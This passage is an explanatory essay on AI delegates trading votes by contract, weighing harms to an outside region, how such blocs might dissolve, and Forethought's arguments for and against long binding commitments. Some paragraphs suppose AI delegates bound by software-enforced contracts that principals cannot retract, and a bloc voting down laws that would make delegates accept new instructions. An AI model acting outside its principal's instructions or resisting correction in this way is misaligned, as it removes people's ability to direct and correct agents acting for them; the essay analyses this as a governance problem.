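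An efficient result can still be hard on outsiders. Suppose A and B have agreed on their two projects, and C asks them to add its own. This would lower A's and B's payoffs by 2 each and raise C's by 5, so the total rises by 1. Since A and B can block the change, C has to promise them a total of 4 to make up for their losses. The comprehensive package then passes, A and B keep 3 each, and C ends up with −3 instead of −4. The promises bring about the package with the highest total, but C gives up 4 of the 5 it gains.

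### What might still dissolve the bloc

A contract between delegates lasts only as long as their principals support it. In the parliamentary model, when a person loses faith in a theory, that theory loses some of its delegates. A participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned that delegates might insure one another against such losses, but thought this would only complicate the model.

Real principals could withdraw their delegates or retrain them. A and B together have two thirds of the votes, so they lose their majority once a quarter of their members have left. If 5 per cent of the remaining members left each year and voted against the bloc, and nobody replaced them, the bloc would lose its majority in the sixth year. C could speed this up by making its offers to the principals instead of their delegates. To prevent that, A and B would have to make their members give up the right to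 change delegates, which is a far larger concession than a promise about road projects.

Unforeseen issues would create a different problem for the bloc. Suppose B's project one year lowers A's payoff by 6 instead of the usual 2. A then loses 1 overall by honouring the contract, even though its own project passes. A contract that lists the projects it covers leaves new ones open to rival offers, while one that covers everything may require members to vote for things they would never have agreed to.

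Newberry and Ord describe a similar dilemma for the moral parliament. If it makes decisions one at a time, it may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. If it decides everything at once, the problem becomes too complicated to solve.

Courts might also refuse to enforce the contract. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that most democracies prohibit selling votes, although vote swapping between citizens is effectively legal in the United States and legislators do it routinely. Common-law courts generally won't let people sign away income from contracts that don't exist yet, which suggests they would be wary of promises about votes on unknown future proposals.

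But a court's refusal to enforce a contract matters little if software carries it out anyway. Forethought expects that many unusual deals would be unenforceable in court without being illegal, so people would have to enforce them privately. A government trying to dissolve a bloc of AI delegates that had bound themselves by contract would probably have to stop counting the votes they cast under it, or require every delegate to accept new instructions from its principal. If the bloc already controlled the legislature, it could vote down a law that did either.

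### Should a delegate be able to bind its principal for long?

Forethought's main argument for long commitments is that some good deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. It imagines two great powers with equal chances of gaining complete dominance through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the midpoint between 1 and 10,000 on that scale. An agreement to share would give each 5,000, but once one side has pulled ahead, it no longer has a reason to sign.

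This reasoning supports an early comprehensive package among the three regions, but not an early contract between A and B. Forethought's case for allowing voluntary deals depends on everyone involved gaining and nobody else being hurt, and A and B's contract leaves C worse off by 4 a year.

The main argument against long commitments is that people will make them before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought compares such commitments to the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. A delegate adds the risk that it may have misunderstood its principal. The Stanford agents predicted their students' votes correctly only 62 per cent of the time, and an irrevocable contract would make such errors permanent.

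Forethought suggests several safeguards, including tests of whether people understand a deal and procedures for voiding one that was clearly unwise when they made it. Courts already release people from contracts signed by mistake or under duress, but not from contracts that were just unwise.

A cap on how much anyone can commit would be simpler. Forethought gives the example of 10 per cent of a person's future resources. If people could bind only 10 per cent of their votes on each issue, A and B would control less than 7 per cent of all votes by contract. But the cap would also keep all three regions from guaranteeing the comprehensive package.

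Another option is an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But Forethought warns that as an expiry date approaches, the sides may compete for a stronger bargaining position, and the agreement may collapse early. If A and B set an expiry date, C would also know when to have its next offer ready.

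Lawmakers could instead allow long contracts only when every bloc signs. This would permit the comprehensive package and forbid a permanent alliance of A and B. But each bloc could then hold out for better terms, and somebody would have to decide which groups count as blocs.
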